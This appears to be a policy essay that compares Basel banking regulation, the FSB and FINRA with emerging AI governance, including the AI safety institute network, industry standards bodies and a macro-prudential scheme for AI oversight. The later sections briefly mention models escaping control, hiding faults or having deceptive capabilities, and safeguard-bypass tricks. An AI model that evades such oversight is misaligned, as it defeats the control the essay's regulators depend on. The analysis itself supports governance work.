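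Legitimacy also affects compliance, since a network without legal force depends on governments' willingness to follow its standards. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out that some states have refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions they had no part in drafting, and have pushed for a UN process instead.

### Countries that adopt rules they did not write

Twelve countries agreed the 1988 Basel Accord, and it spread to more than 100. Barr and Miller (2006) argue in *Global Administrative Law* that many of the other adopters had little real choice, because their banks needed access to the main financial centres and the IMF and the World Bank treated Basel rules as a sign of sound policy. Later research found less direct pressure from the IMF and the World Bank, but the other adopters still had no vote on the text.

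Several large developing countries objected to its successor, Basel II, which let sophisticated banks calculate their own risk weights. India's central bank complained that banks in developing countries would not qualify to do this and would need significantly more capital. China's central bank thought the proposals mainly suited large, complex banks in the rich countries on the Committee. An official impact study in 2006 gave these complaints some support, estimating that banks using the most advanced approach could need up to 26.7% less capital, while banks on the standard approach would need 1.7% more.

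Lall (2012) reports in *From failure to failure* that five developing countries raised the problem at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002. The Basel Committee's chairman, William McDonough, accused them of trying to "derail the whole process". Two years later the Committee adopted Basel II with only minor changes to its treatment of credit risk.

A government that adopts a rule mainly to satisfy outsiders has little reason to assign scarce examiners to enforce it, which helps explain the mock compliance that Andrew Walter found in Asia. The rules may also fit small domestic banks badly. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* points out that the Basel standards are meant for banks with trillions of dollars in assets.

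In AI, the best-known measure of exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body checked which countries had taken part in each of seven non-UN initiatives, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives |
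|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Some exclusion was inevitable because the sample includes texts from the G7 and the G20, which most countries could not have joined. Lack of expertise explains only part of it, since nine of the 118 excluded countries were among the world's top 60 AI nations, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The count also treats signing a text as taking part in governance. Participation has improved by that measure. Nawar's *Global AI governance at a crossroads* reports that 86 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. But a country can endorse a mild declaration without influencing how anyone tests a frontier model.

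The Network's members do have that influence. They include one African country and none from Latin America or the Middle East, and together have about a seventh of the world's population. For now the exclusion does less harm than it did in banking, because the Network's guidance is voluntary and sets no limits. The exclusion would matter more if lenders, customers or larger governments began to expect tests that follow the guidance. A country with no staff to run such tests might copy the requirement into law and then accept whatever certificate a developer supplied.

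In 2011 the FSB set up six regional groups to reach non-members, bringing its members together with about 70 other jurisdictions. Officials from those jurisdictions can hear about new standards early and raise objections before the text is final, which developing countries could rarely do with Basel II. But they have no part in the FSB's decisions, which its members make by consensus, so the groups have improved consultation much more than representation. The Basel Committee took a different approach in 2022, when it published advice on applying its standards in simpler form to smaller banks, which makes the rules easier to apply but doesn't change which countries write them.

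The UN has gone further on representation. The advisory body recommended a scientific panel on AI and a policy dialogue open to every member state, and the UN has since created both. When the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, 170 countries took part. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who helped lead the dialogue's work on safety, have since pointed out that the panel has no formal channel into the negotiations, although the advisory body had wanted the dialogue to discuss the panel's reports. They also want a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel.

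Even universal participation may change little within countries. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into practice. Countries outside the Network can also turn to the new organisation in Shanghai, though joining it would not give them a say in the Network's methods.

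### Did the banks capture Basel II?

Lall argues that large banks captured Basel II mainly because they got involved in the process before other groups did. In 1998 the Basel Committee set out to replace the 1988 Accord without reducing the overall level of capital in the banking system. Its 2004 agreement let large banks use their own models for credit risk, and an American impact study found that this would cut their minimum capital requirements by an average of 15.5%.

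The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington lobby group for large international banks, had asked for this as early as November 1997. It had unusually good information about the Committee's plans, partly because a former Committee chairman had helped to found it and McDonough was a close friend of its managing director. Economists at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve doubted that the models were ready, and the Committee gave the idea only a few paragraphs in its 1999 draft. The IIF kept lobbying, and by mid-2000 every member of the Committee supported the idea. Small American banks learned of it from the 2001 draft. By then the Committee was under pressure to finish, and large banks had spent heavily on new systems.

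On Lall's account, an early advantage should matter much less when a well-informed legislature can reject the result. Few legislators could follow the details of capital rules, so the banks' early advantage lasted. The banks also won on subjects other than credit risk. In 2001 the Committee dropped a proposed charge for credit derivatives after the industry's trade association lobbied against it. A former Committee member told Lall that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

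Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews to study the same negotiations and reached a different conclusion. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but found that access did not always bring influence, and that lobbyists who did have influence sometimes made the rules stricter. His doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), had found that lobbying success depended strongly on whether businesses disagreed among themselves, and that no single condition guaranteed it. In *Leveraged Interests*, Pagliari and Young later argued that financial firms gain influence by forming coalitions with other businesses that a rule would affect indirectly.

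Banks generally opposed the charge for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and computer failures. Barr and Miller describe how the Committee softened the charge but kept it, which fits Young's account. Lall concentrates on provisions where the banks got what they wanted, so his cases show how capture could happen but not how often lobbying failed.

*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring that. It compares banks' public responses with leaked records of the positions that regulators from five countries took on Basel II and Basel III. A regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. Smaller banks had no such effect, even where they had a larger combined share of the domestic market. The link was strongest for regulators who had previously worked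 at large banks.

In October 2015 Andreas Dombret of the Bundesbank called output floors a reasonable approach, but in November 2016 he said that Germany wanted the negotiations to end without one. He may have come to believe that a floor would harm German lending, but the new position also suited Germany's largest banks.

The Committee weakened, delayed or dropped proposals on 11 of the 30 issues that Haselmann and colleagues examined. This supports Lall's account of whose objections regulators took most seriously, and Young's account of how often those objections failed to change the outcome. The 11 issues may still have been the ones that mattered most to the banks.

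Lall's verdict that Basel III failed in the same way now looks too harsh. When he wrote, the Committee had not made the leverage ratio binding or questioned banks' use of their own models. It has since made the ratio binding, and it agreed the output floor despite German opposition. Commain (2022), reassessing the completed reform, also found that lobbying failed where conditions did not favour it. But these changes came more than a decade after the crisis began.

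### Company influence on AI texts

Companies did not need to capture anyone to influence the summit pledges, because they were the signatories and each could refuse to sign a text it disliked. Lobbying may be one reason the pledges became milder between Seoul and New Delhi, but India also wanted to concentrate on development, and the United States opposed global governance. IAPS found that the New Delhi declaration, which governments rather than companies endorsed, consisted largely of aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions. Governments have not published successive drafts of the summit texts, so outsiders cannot trace who changed what in the way Lall did for Basel II.

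The EU's Code of Practice has a better record. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, invited comments from nearly 1,000 participants and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. But it also gave developers of general-purpose models separate workshops with the experts, which campaign groups criticized as privileged access.

The Code's first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among its systemic risks. The final version names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which count as systemic. The change made the Code less demanding for companies. It may also reflect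 the experts' reading of the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities.

Companies did not get everything they wanted. The Code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and Meta refused to sign it. The result looks more like Young's account of Basel II than Lall's, although this is only one case.

Links to industry do not always predict what someone will recommend. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016. The digital rights group Access Now left in 2020 because it concluded that the organisation was not changing its member companies' attitudes. Yet Finlay and Zamora want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which is stricter than anything the companies promised in Seoul.

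The Network could become vulnerable to the early advantage Lall describes. According to AISI, the Network's open questions about evaluation came from discussions between its members and the AI industry in San Diego, months before it finished its guidance. This did little harm, since companies and the public both benefit from accurate tests. But if the Network began to discuss a limit on dangerous capabilities, the companies that heard first could shape the options before anyone else knew about the discussion. An industry-funded regulator would face a similar risk.

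### Officials whom no legislature instructed

The Basel Committee's members are insulated from elected politicians at home and negotiate abroad without instructions from a legislature. The Committee drafted the 1988 Accord in closed meetings and announced it with little explanation. John LaFalce, a former senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees banking, later called the whole Basel process "fundamentally flawed".

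The Committee was much more open when it wrote Basel II. It published a first paper in June 1999 and received more than 200 comments. Its second proposal, in January 2001, ran to 541 pages with supporting documents and drew 259 comments, which the Committee put on its website. The third, in 2003, drew 187 comments. More than 350 banks in over 40 countries supplied data for studies of the new rules' likely effects.

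Some comments seem to have influenced the Committee. It lowered the charge for loans to small businesses after German banks, and then Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, objected. It also changed its treatment of securitisation and credit cards. Barr and Miller caution that these changes may partly reflect arguments among the regulators themselves. They also found that most comments came from large banks and their associations, while one of the 259 responses to the 2001 proposal came from a community group.

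Barr and Miller mainly argue that the public gets a second chance to influence a standard when each country turns it into domestic rules. Critics replied that this was a formality, because no regulator would reopen a deal it had just made abroad. The American proposal for the last part of Basel III, which Barr led at the Federal Reserve, is good evidence against the critics, because domestic opposition stopped it. But large banks led that opposition. Public consultation makes officials less insulated, and it also gives the best-organised industry another chance to weaken a standard.

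AI safety institutes are much closer to ministers than central banks are, but most legislatures have given the institutes no more instruction than they have given the banks. For example, neither Parliament nor Congress decided what the British and American institutes should agree with their foreign partners.

The Network does not appear to have published a draft of its July 2026 guidance for public comment. The guidance builds on an American draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. Someone in Nairobi or Sydney who wanted to influence the Network's text at that stage would have had to write to an American agency, and might not have known that the draft would matter outside the United States.

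Researchers and companies attended the Network's San Diego meeting in December 2025, and civil society organisations joined its members in Seoul the following July, according to AISI. But the Seoul meeting coincided with the completion of the guidance, too late for those organisations to change the text.

A full consultation would have added perhaps three months to a project that already took 20, which is a fair reason to skip it when the advice is technical and voluntary. That reason weakens as governments put their authority behind the text. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), presents the text as help for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The Network could publish its next draft, on AI agents, for comment and then publish the comments it receives, as the Basel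 Committee does. Companies will respond without being asked, but the Network would have to seek out consumer groups and smaller countries.

### When every regulator makes the same mistake

Uniform rules can spread a mistake as effectively as they spread good practice. The Basel Committee's trust in banks' risk models before 2008 is the best-known example.

Many banks measured their trading risk with value-at-risk models, which typically estimated the loss a bank should exceed on only one day in 100. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula instead. Two years later it accepted the banks' models, although its own test had shown that different models produced very different capital charges for the same portfolio.

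There were clear warnings about banks' risk models before Basel II. In one quarter around the Russian debt crisis of 1998, the American bank Bankers Trust had five daily losses above the level that its model predicted would be exceeded on one day in 100. If the model had been right and each day's result independent, the chance of five or more such days in a quarter would have been less than one in 2,000. In practice, bad days cluster because a crisis lasts for weeks, and this is when a bank most needs its capital. In December 1998, the IMF criticised the models for giving too little weight to extreme events. According to Lall, nobody on the Committee questioned their continued use in 1999.

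The Committee was also too optimistic about securitisations. In 1999 it proposed a 20% risk weight for those with the best credit rating, but by 2004 it had cut this to 7% for banks using the advanced approach. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the capital required against $100 million of these securities fell from $1.6 million to $560,000. Highly rated mortgage securities then caused some of the largest losses of the crisis.

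Regulators in all the main financial centres had accepted the same kind of model, though Basel II did not cause the crisis by itself and American banks were not yet using it when the crisis began. Haselmann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Roberta Romano's argument that harmonised rules can amplify regulators' errors and lead banks everywhere to adopt similar strategies. If only one country's rules had contained the mistake, regulators could have compared its banking system with others.

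To improve its treatment of trading risk, the Committee replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, which averages the losses on the worst days and so better reflects how severe they could be. The change is part of the trading-book rules that the European Union and the United States have delayed, so both will have taken more than 30 years to correct a mistake that the Committee accepted in 1995.

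AI evaluators, too, may share a blind spot for risks that are hard to score. A hacking puzzle is fairly easy to score because the model either gets into the system or does not. Testing whether a model treats loan applicants unfairly is harder because a tester has to compare its answers for many different people and decide which differences are unjustified. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns more generally in its guidance that automation can favour what a machine can easily score over what evaluators want to know.

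Politics has pushed in the same direction. The British institute stopped covering bias in 2025, and the EU dropped discrimination from the Code's list of compulsory risks. The blind spot is partial. The Network's joint tests have covered privacy and fraud, and its members agree that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Government institutes also have good reason to prioritize cyberattacks and biological weapons, which could kill many people and which intelligence agencies understand better than consumer regulators do. But this division of work is safe only if another agency tests for social harms.

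Eighteen civil society organisations tried to widen the tests during the American consultation. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the draft for aiming to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, says the organisations also wanted explicit civil rights requirements and new benchmarks for areas such as housing and lending. The Network included no civil rights requirement in its guidance four months later. It had limited the document to existing benchmarks, so it was unlikely to require new ones.

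Shared software could also lead the institutes to make the same technical error. The Network recommends established testing software because evaluators who write their own code often make mistakes. But in the first joint test, the institutes discovered that Singapore's mathematics score was faulty because the American and British teams got a different result. If all three had used the same faulty program, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to check them. The institutes could reduce this risk with little extra work by having one team repeat important tests with independent code.

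### Did agreement depend on a small club?

Defenders of the early Basel Committee can reply that excluding most countries made agreement possible. Barr and Miller describe a club kept small and homogeneous so that its members could trust one another and act quickly. American and British officials settled their common capital rule in three months in 1986–87. A conference of 100 governments would probably have taken years, leaving the developing countries that later copied the Accord without a model. Roberts and colleagues similarly suggest that, legitimacy aside, an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks from AI.

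The Basel Committee reached agreement faster after it expanded in 2009, which is evidence against the reply that agreement depends on a small club. That year the Committee grew from 13 countries to 27 members, adding China, India, Brazil and others, and the FSB gave seats to every G20 country. The larger Committee took nine months to get from its first Basel III proposals to agreed ratios, whereas the smaller one had taken five years for Basel II.

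The financial crisis explains much of that speed, and G20 leaders had also set a deadline. The larger Committee then took until December 2017 to agree on the last part of Basel III. But the hardest dispute, over banks' use of their own risk models, was mainly between European and American regulators, who had been members from the start. There is little sign that the newcomers caused the delay, and China, one of those newcomers, applied the final rules sooner than either side in that dispute.

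The newcomers had to accept decisions that existing members had already made. The rules still let banks use their own risk models after the expansion, although developing countries had objected to this in 2001. A seat is worth less to a country that joins after the main choices have been made, and small American banks had so little influence on Basel II for the same reason.

The reply is therefore convincing for the first agreement but much weaker as a reason to keep others out afterwards. The Network has had the same ten members since its launch, and it has not yet set any limits that newcomers would have to accept. Admitting China would be difficult while it and the United States guard their test results from each other. India and Brazil already work with most of the Network's members at the FSB, and neither trains models that would make the United States as reluctant to share its testing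 methods as it is with China.

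## Proposals to give AI governance finance-style enforcement

Adding India and Brazil would make the Network more representative, but it would still have no way to penalise anyone who ignored its guidance. Since 2023, researchers, company executives and officials have proposed several ways to penalise non-compliance, most borrowed from finance.

| Proposal | Who sets the rule | Who checks | What happens to a violator |
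|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | A new international organisation | The organisation checks states, and national regulators check companies | Certified countries restrict trade with the state |
| A US standards body with federal oversight | The body, with help from government agencies | The body, before a model's release | Eventually, no deployment in the United States |
| The companies' own standards authority | The authority | Probably outside auditors that it certifies | Not yet specified |
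| Safety buffers modelled on Basel III | A government coordinator in each jurisdiction | The coordinator and outside auditors | Nothing during a voluntary pilot, legal penalties later |
| The FSB chair's request for safe model release | Each government | Each government | Nothing |

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's regulation of civilian frontier AI met agreed minimum standards. National regulators would apply the standards to developers, as bank supervisors do with Basel rules, so companies would not have to reveal trade secrets to foreign inspectors. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

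Certified countries would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include its AI, and could refuse to sell it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest eventually requiring countries to impose these restrictions to keep their own certification. With ordinary sanctions, each government is tempted to keep trading and let the others bear the cost. Under this rule, a government that kept trading would risk losing its certification and its access to other certified countries' markets.

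Aviation, one of the proposal's models, shows how this can work. In 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that its Mexican counterpart fell short of international safety standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the Mexican regulator met those standards in 2023. The airlines therefore had a commercial reason to want stricter supervision at home.

Certification would provide much of what the summit pledges lack, because companies would answer to a public regulator, undergo outside review and face a penalty that matters to them. But it would not set the standard that companies must meet. Trager and colleagues make the scheme conditional on enough international agreement about minimum rules, and governments have not yet agreed on the level at which a test result becomes unacceptable.

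The import ban would also be hard to apply. A customs officer can identify a chip, but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to write the software in a car. Much of the world's industry now uses AI this way, so a strict ban would cover a very wide range of goods, and a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

Large countries would be harder still to penalise. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is another of the proposal's models, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible grade for rules on disclosing who owns companies, but it has never listed the country. An AI organisation would face this problem with the United States and China, its most important cases.

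Trager and colleagues accept that a small group might have to start the scheme and admit others later. They wanted governments to use a global summit to plan it, and to agree on its structure within six months. None of the four summits held since then has created such an organisation.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies, and those that comply would get access to frontier models and markets. Withholding access would be a simpler penalty, because a developer can close a foreign customer's account far more easily than a customs service can trace AI through a supply chain. But the countries with the best models would control the penalty, so it would do little to discipline the United States. It would also weaken as Chinese open-weight models improved.

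In September 2026, OpenAI asked the US government to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Trade penalties are poorly suited to the danger from these systems because a company could use one model to build a better one for months before anything reached a customer or crossed a border. The existing AI safety institutes could develop tests for such systems, but most would need new legal powers to see work that companies do not share voluntarily.

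### A watchdog modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and charges them fees. Federal law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

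Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Independent technical experts would review the results, and government agencies and national laboratories would help design the tests. Constantin (2026) adds in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

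Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process was shown to work, review would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. This requirement would supply the missing market leverage, including over foreign developers that wanted American customers, much as access to New York provided leverage over Japanese banks after 1987. But a review before release would not cover a developer's internal use of its models.

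Hassabis's rivals welcomed the plan, although they disagree about who should make the final decision. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the day it starts work.

The White House was already considering its own version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's recent interventions in their releases were excessive, and a permanent body would make such decisions more predictable. Financial firms, which worry about AI-assisted hacking, would set the standards together with the AI industry, so some of the likely victims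 would have a say, but only well-organised ones. Officials had not decided on the tests, the funding or the SEC's exact role.

The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the order had stalled by August because it had too little internal support, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

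OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Stan reported that by late September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December, and no one has publicly revived the federal version.

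FINRA is effective because a brokerage firm it expels cannot legally keep operating as a broker. Without a law behind it, the authority would lack that power, and an AI developer it expelled could release its next model the same day. The authority might still be useful, because its members could agree on one format for incident reports, and a company that left after a bad audit would attract attention from customers and insurers. This would improve on the Seoul commitments but would still depend on the companies' consent.

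Government oversight also protects a self-regulator in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with no federal agency above it would be in a weaker position if it tried to block a rival's model. Antitrust law is another risk, since a coordinated slowdown is an agreement among competitors to delay their products.

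Smaller companies have made the political version of this argument. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with those laboratories, but his charge has a precedent in Basel II, where large banks gained a similar advantage from their early start. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are now writing the first draft of their own rules.

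Federal control also has risks. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. A body supervised by the SEC would not fully avoid that control, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president unhappy with a test result could threaten to dismiss the SEC's leaders.

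### Who pays for the tests and who trusts them

Three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations think a FINRA-style body could work, but only if its designers first solve several problems. The first problem they raise is funding. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The specialists compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2007–09 crisis, when the issuer of a security paid the agency that rated it.

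The comparison with rating agencies fits a voluntary testing body better than a compulsory one. An issuer that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another, so strict agencies lost customers. If the law gave every AI developer the same tester, no company could shop around. The companies could still press together for lower fees or easier tests, and a handful of them would supply nearly all of the tester's budget. FINRA's rules require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it. The specialists warn that this safeguard helps less if the outside governors develop their own conflicts of interest.

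One proposal is to fund different tasks from different sources. Only neutral funders would pay for defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". Industry money would go to shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons. This seems workable because writing a definition costs far less than running thousands of tests. Someone would still have to provide the neutral funding every year, and Congress has so far given the American AI centre very little.

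A body with early access to every leading AI model would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. FINRA has never had this secrecy problem, because its examinations do not produce national security secrets. If intelligence agencies protected the body by taking control of its work, it might become one of their branches, but without their involvement there might be nobody to examine the most dangerous capabilities properly.

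The secrecy would make it harder for allies to trust the results, because they would be asked to accept a certificate without seeing the evidence for it. The specialists expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a body that tests only for the dangers companies and security agencies fear, and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Published reviews help bank supervisors trust each other. An American AI body would need something similar, and could perhaps let allied institutes repeat some tests in confidence.

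Even a well-funded and trusted body would be limited by how well it could measure models. Benchmarks soon become too easy, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model or gives it new tools. Banks also change between reports, but they recalculate their ratios on a fixed schedule. A developer could similarly submit a model for retesting after any substantial change, though this would cost more than the single pre-release review that Hassabis describes.

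### Safety buffers that rise with capability

A body that reviews one model at a time could also miss a danger growing at several companies at once. Bank regulators had this problem before 2008, when they examined individual banks but paid too little attention to shared risks. Macro-prudential tools address such risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts these tools to models that developers use internally, which existing product rules mostly miss.

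The first of the scheme's two layers is a system for reporting and responding to problems. Company staff, outside researchers or government testers would report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control or had hidden faults. A government coordinator would rank the reports and pass each one to a group of specialists with a prepared response, such as disconnecting the model from the network. The coordinator would also notice if the same trick for bypassing safeguards worked at two companies within a short time, which neither company could see alone.

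The second layer would set how many precautions a model needs, using three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a faulty model could do. It multiplies the model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy factor of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. If the company isolated the model, cutting its reach to 0.05, the score would fall to 4. Mehta would set a small minimum for reach so that an isolated but very capable model never counted as harmless.

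The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by the testers' independence and access. If an independent institute spent 1,000 hours testing a model with only ordinary public access, Mehta's illustrative access weight of 0.2 would reduce this to 200 hours. With full access to the model's internals, all 1,000 would count. Unlike the Seoul commitments, this measure would therefore give a company that wanted credit for outside testing a reason to give testers more access. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile instructions and during long tasks.

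A model with a high damage score, few weighted testing hours or inconsistent behaviour would need more safeguards, which might include further testing, an independent audit, access to fewer tools or slower deployment. The requirements would also rise for everyone when AI was advancing unusually fast. Mehta's Capability Surge Index would track how quickly the leading companies' combined damage scores were growing, along with results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks for agents. As with Basel's countercyclical buffer, officials would have to respond publicly to the index but could depart from it.

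The index's main component could miss an industry-wide rise in autonomy, because Mehta defines the autonomy and reach factors relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company doubled its models' autonomy in a year and nothing else changed, the factors and the combined score would stay the same. The other two inputs might reflect the increase, but a fixed scale for autonomy would do so more reliably.

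Mehta matches six financial mechanisms to AI equivalents, and identifies where something similar already exists.

| Financial mechanism | AI equivalent | Existing version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital buffers | More safeguards for riskier models | None |
| Stricter rules for the most important banks | Stricter rules for the most important developers | Partial, in the EU AI Act |
| Countercyclical buffers | Tighter controls when capabilities surge | None |
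| Public disclosure | Publishing compute use, test results and incidents | Partial, in EU law and voluntary reports |
| "Living wills" for failing banks | Plans for shutting down dangerous models | Partial, in some developers' earlier pause commitments |
| Central banks' technical staff | Government experts who can check developers' claims | The AI safety institutes |

The comparison with banking is weakest for the buffers. Bank capital absorbs losses after something goes wrong, whereas extra testing may prevent an accident but can't cover the losses if one happens. Mehta acknowledges related differences, including that no central bank could rescue the system if a dangerous model spread. He also concedes that the ratios could create false confidence, because they rest on estimates that nobody has yet calibrated.

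Companies would have a reason to report low factors, much as banks choose favourable risk weights. Mehta's proposed remedy resembles the output floor. Any trained evaluator would assign the factors from the same standard tables, and a company would publish the standard score next to its own. This would improve on current safety frameworks.

The more immediate problem is who would host the scheme in America. Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and AI centre, starting with a voluntary pilot, but neither can require companies to report incidents. He also worries that a government could use the reports to spy on developers or punish those out of favour, a reasonable fear after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He proposes legal limits on how officials may use the data, and an expiry date so that the scheme ends unless legislators renew it.

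### The FSB's warning and the 2027 G20

The strongest call for action from inside the financial system came in August 2026, when Bailey (2026) warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that frontier AI could make cyberattacks faster, cheaper and larger.

According to the FSB (2026), Bailey called on jurisdictions to prioritize support for the safe and responsible release and deployment of models. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that many countries still lacked safeguards for this, and that Bailey wanted them to coordinate their measures. Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for successful attacks by making sure they could rebuild critical systems from scratch and checking that their main suppliers could recover too.

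The request to governments concerns how developers release models, which the FSB has no power to regulate. Bailey set no threshold or deadline and named no body to check compliance. But he gave finance ministers a reason to care about other countries' AI rules, saying that differences in countries' laws and defences could themselves be a source of vulnerability (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). The Basel Committee began with a similar concern about banks.

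The FSB's twelve sound practices are a separate project, since they concern only financial firms' own use of AI. According to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026), the FSB sent the final version to the G20 in October and said that safe adoption of AI would remain on its agenda in 2027.

In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board for AI, modelled on the FSB. The board could monitor risks and publish peer reviews from the start, but unlike the FSB, it would have few standards whose implementation it could monitor.

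Britain is well placed to test a more modest version when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027, because it already coordinates the Network and its central bank governor chairs the FSB. It could ask the two bodies to work out together what evidence of testing a bank should demand before buying an AI model. Bank supervisors could then add those requirements to their own rules without waiting for a new AI regulator. These rules would reach developers only through their financial customers. Both the United States and China would have to agree to any G20 text on the release of AI models.
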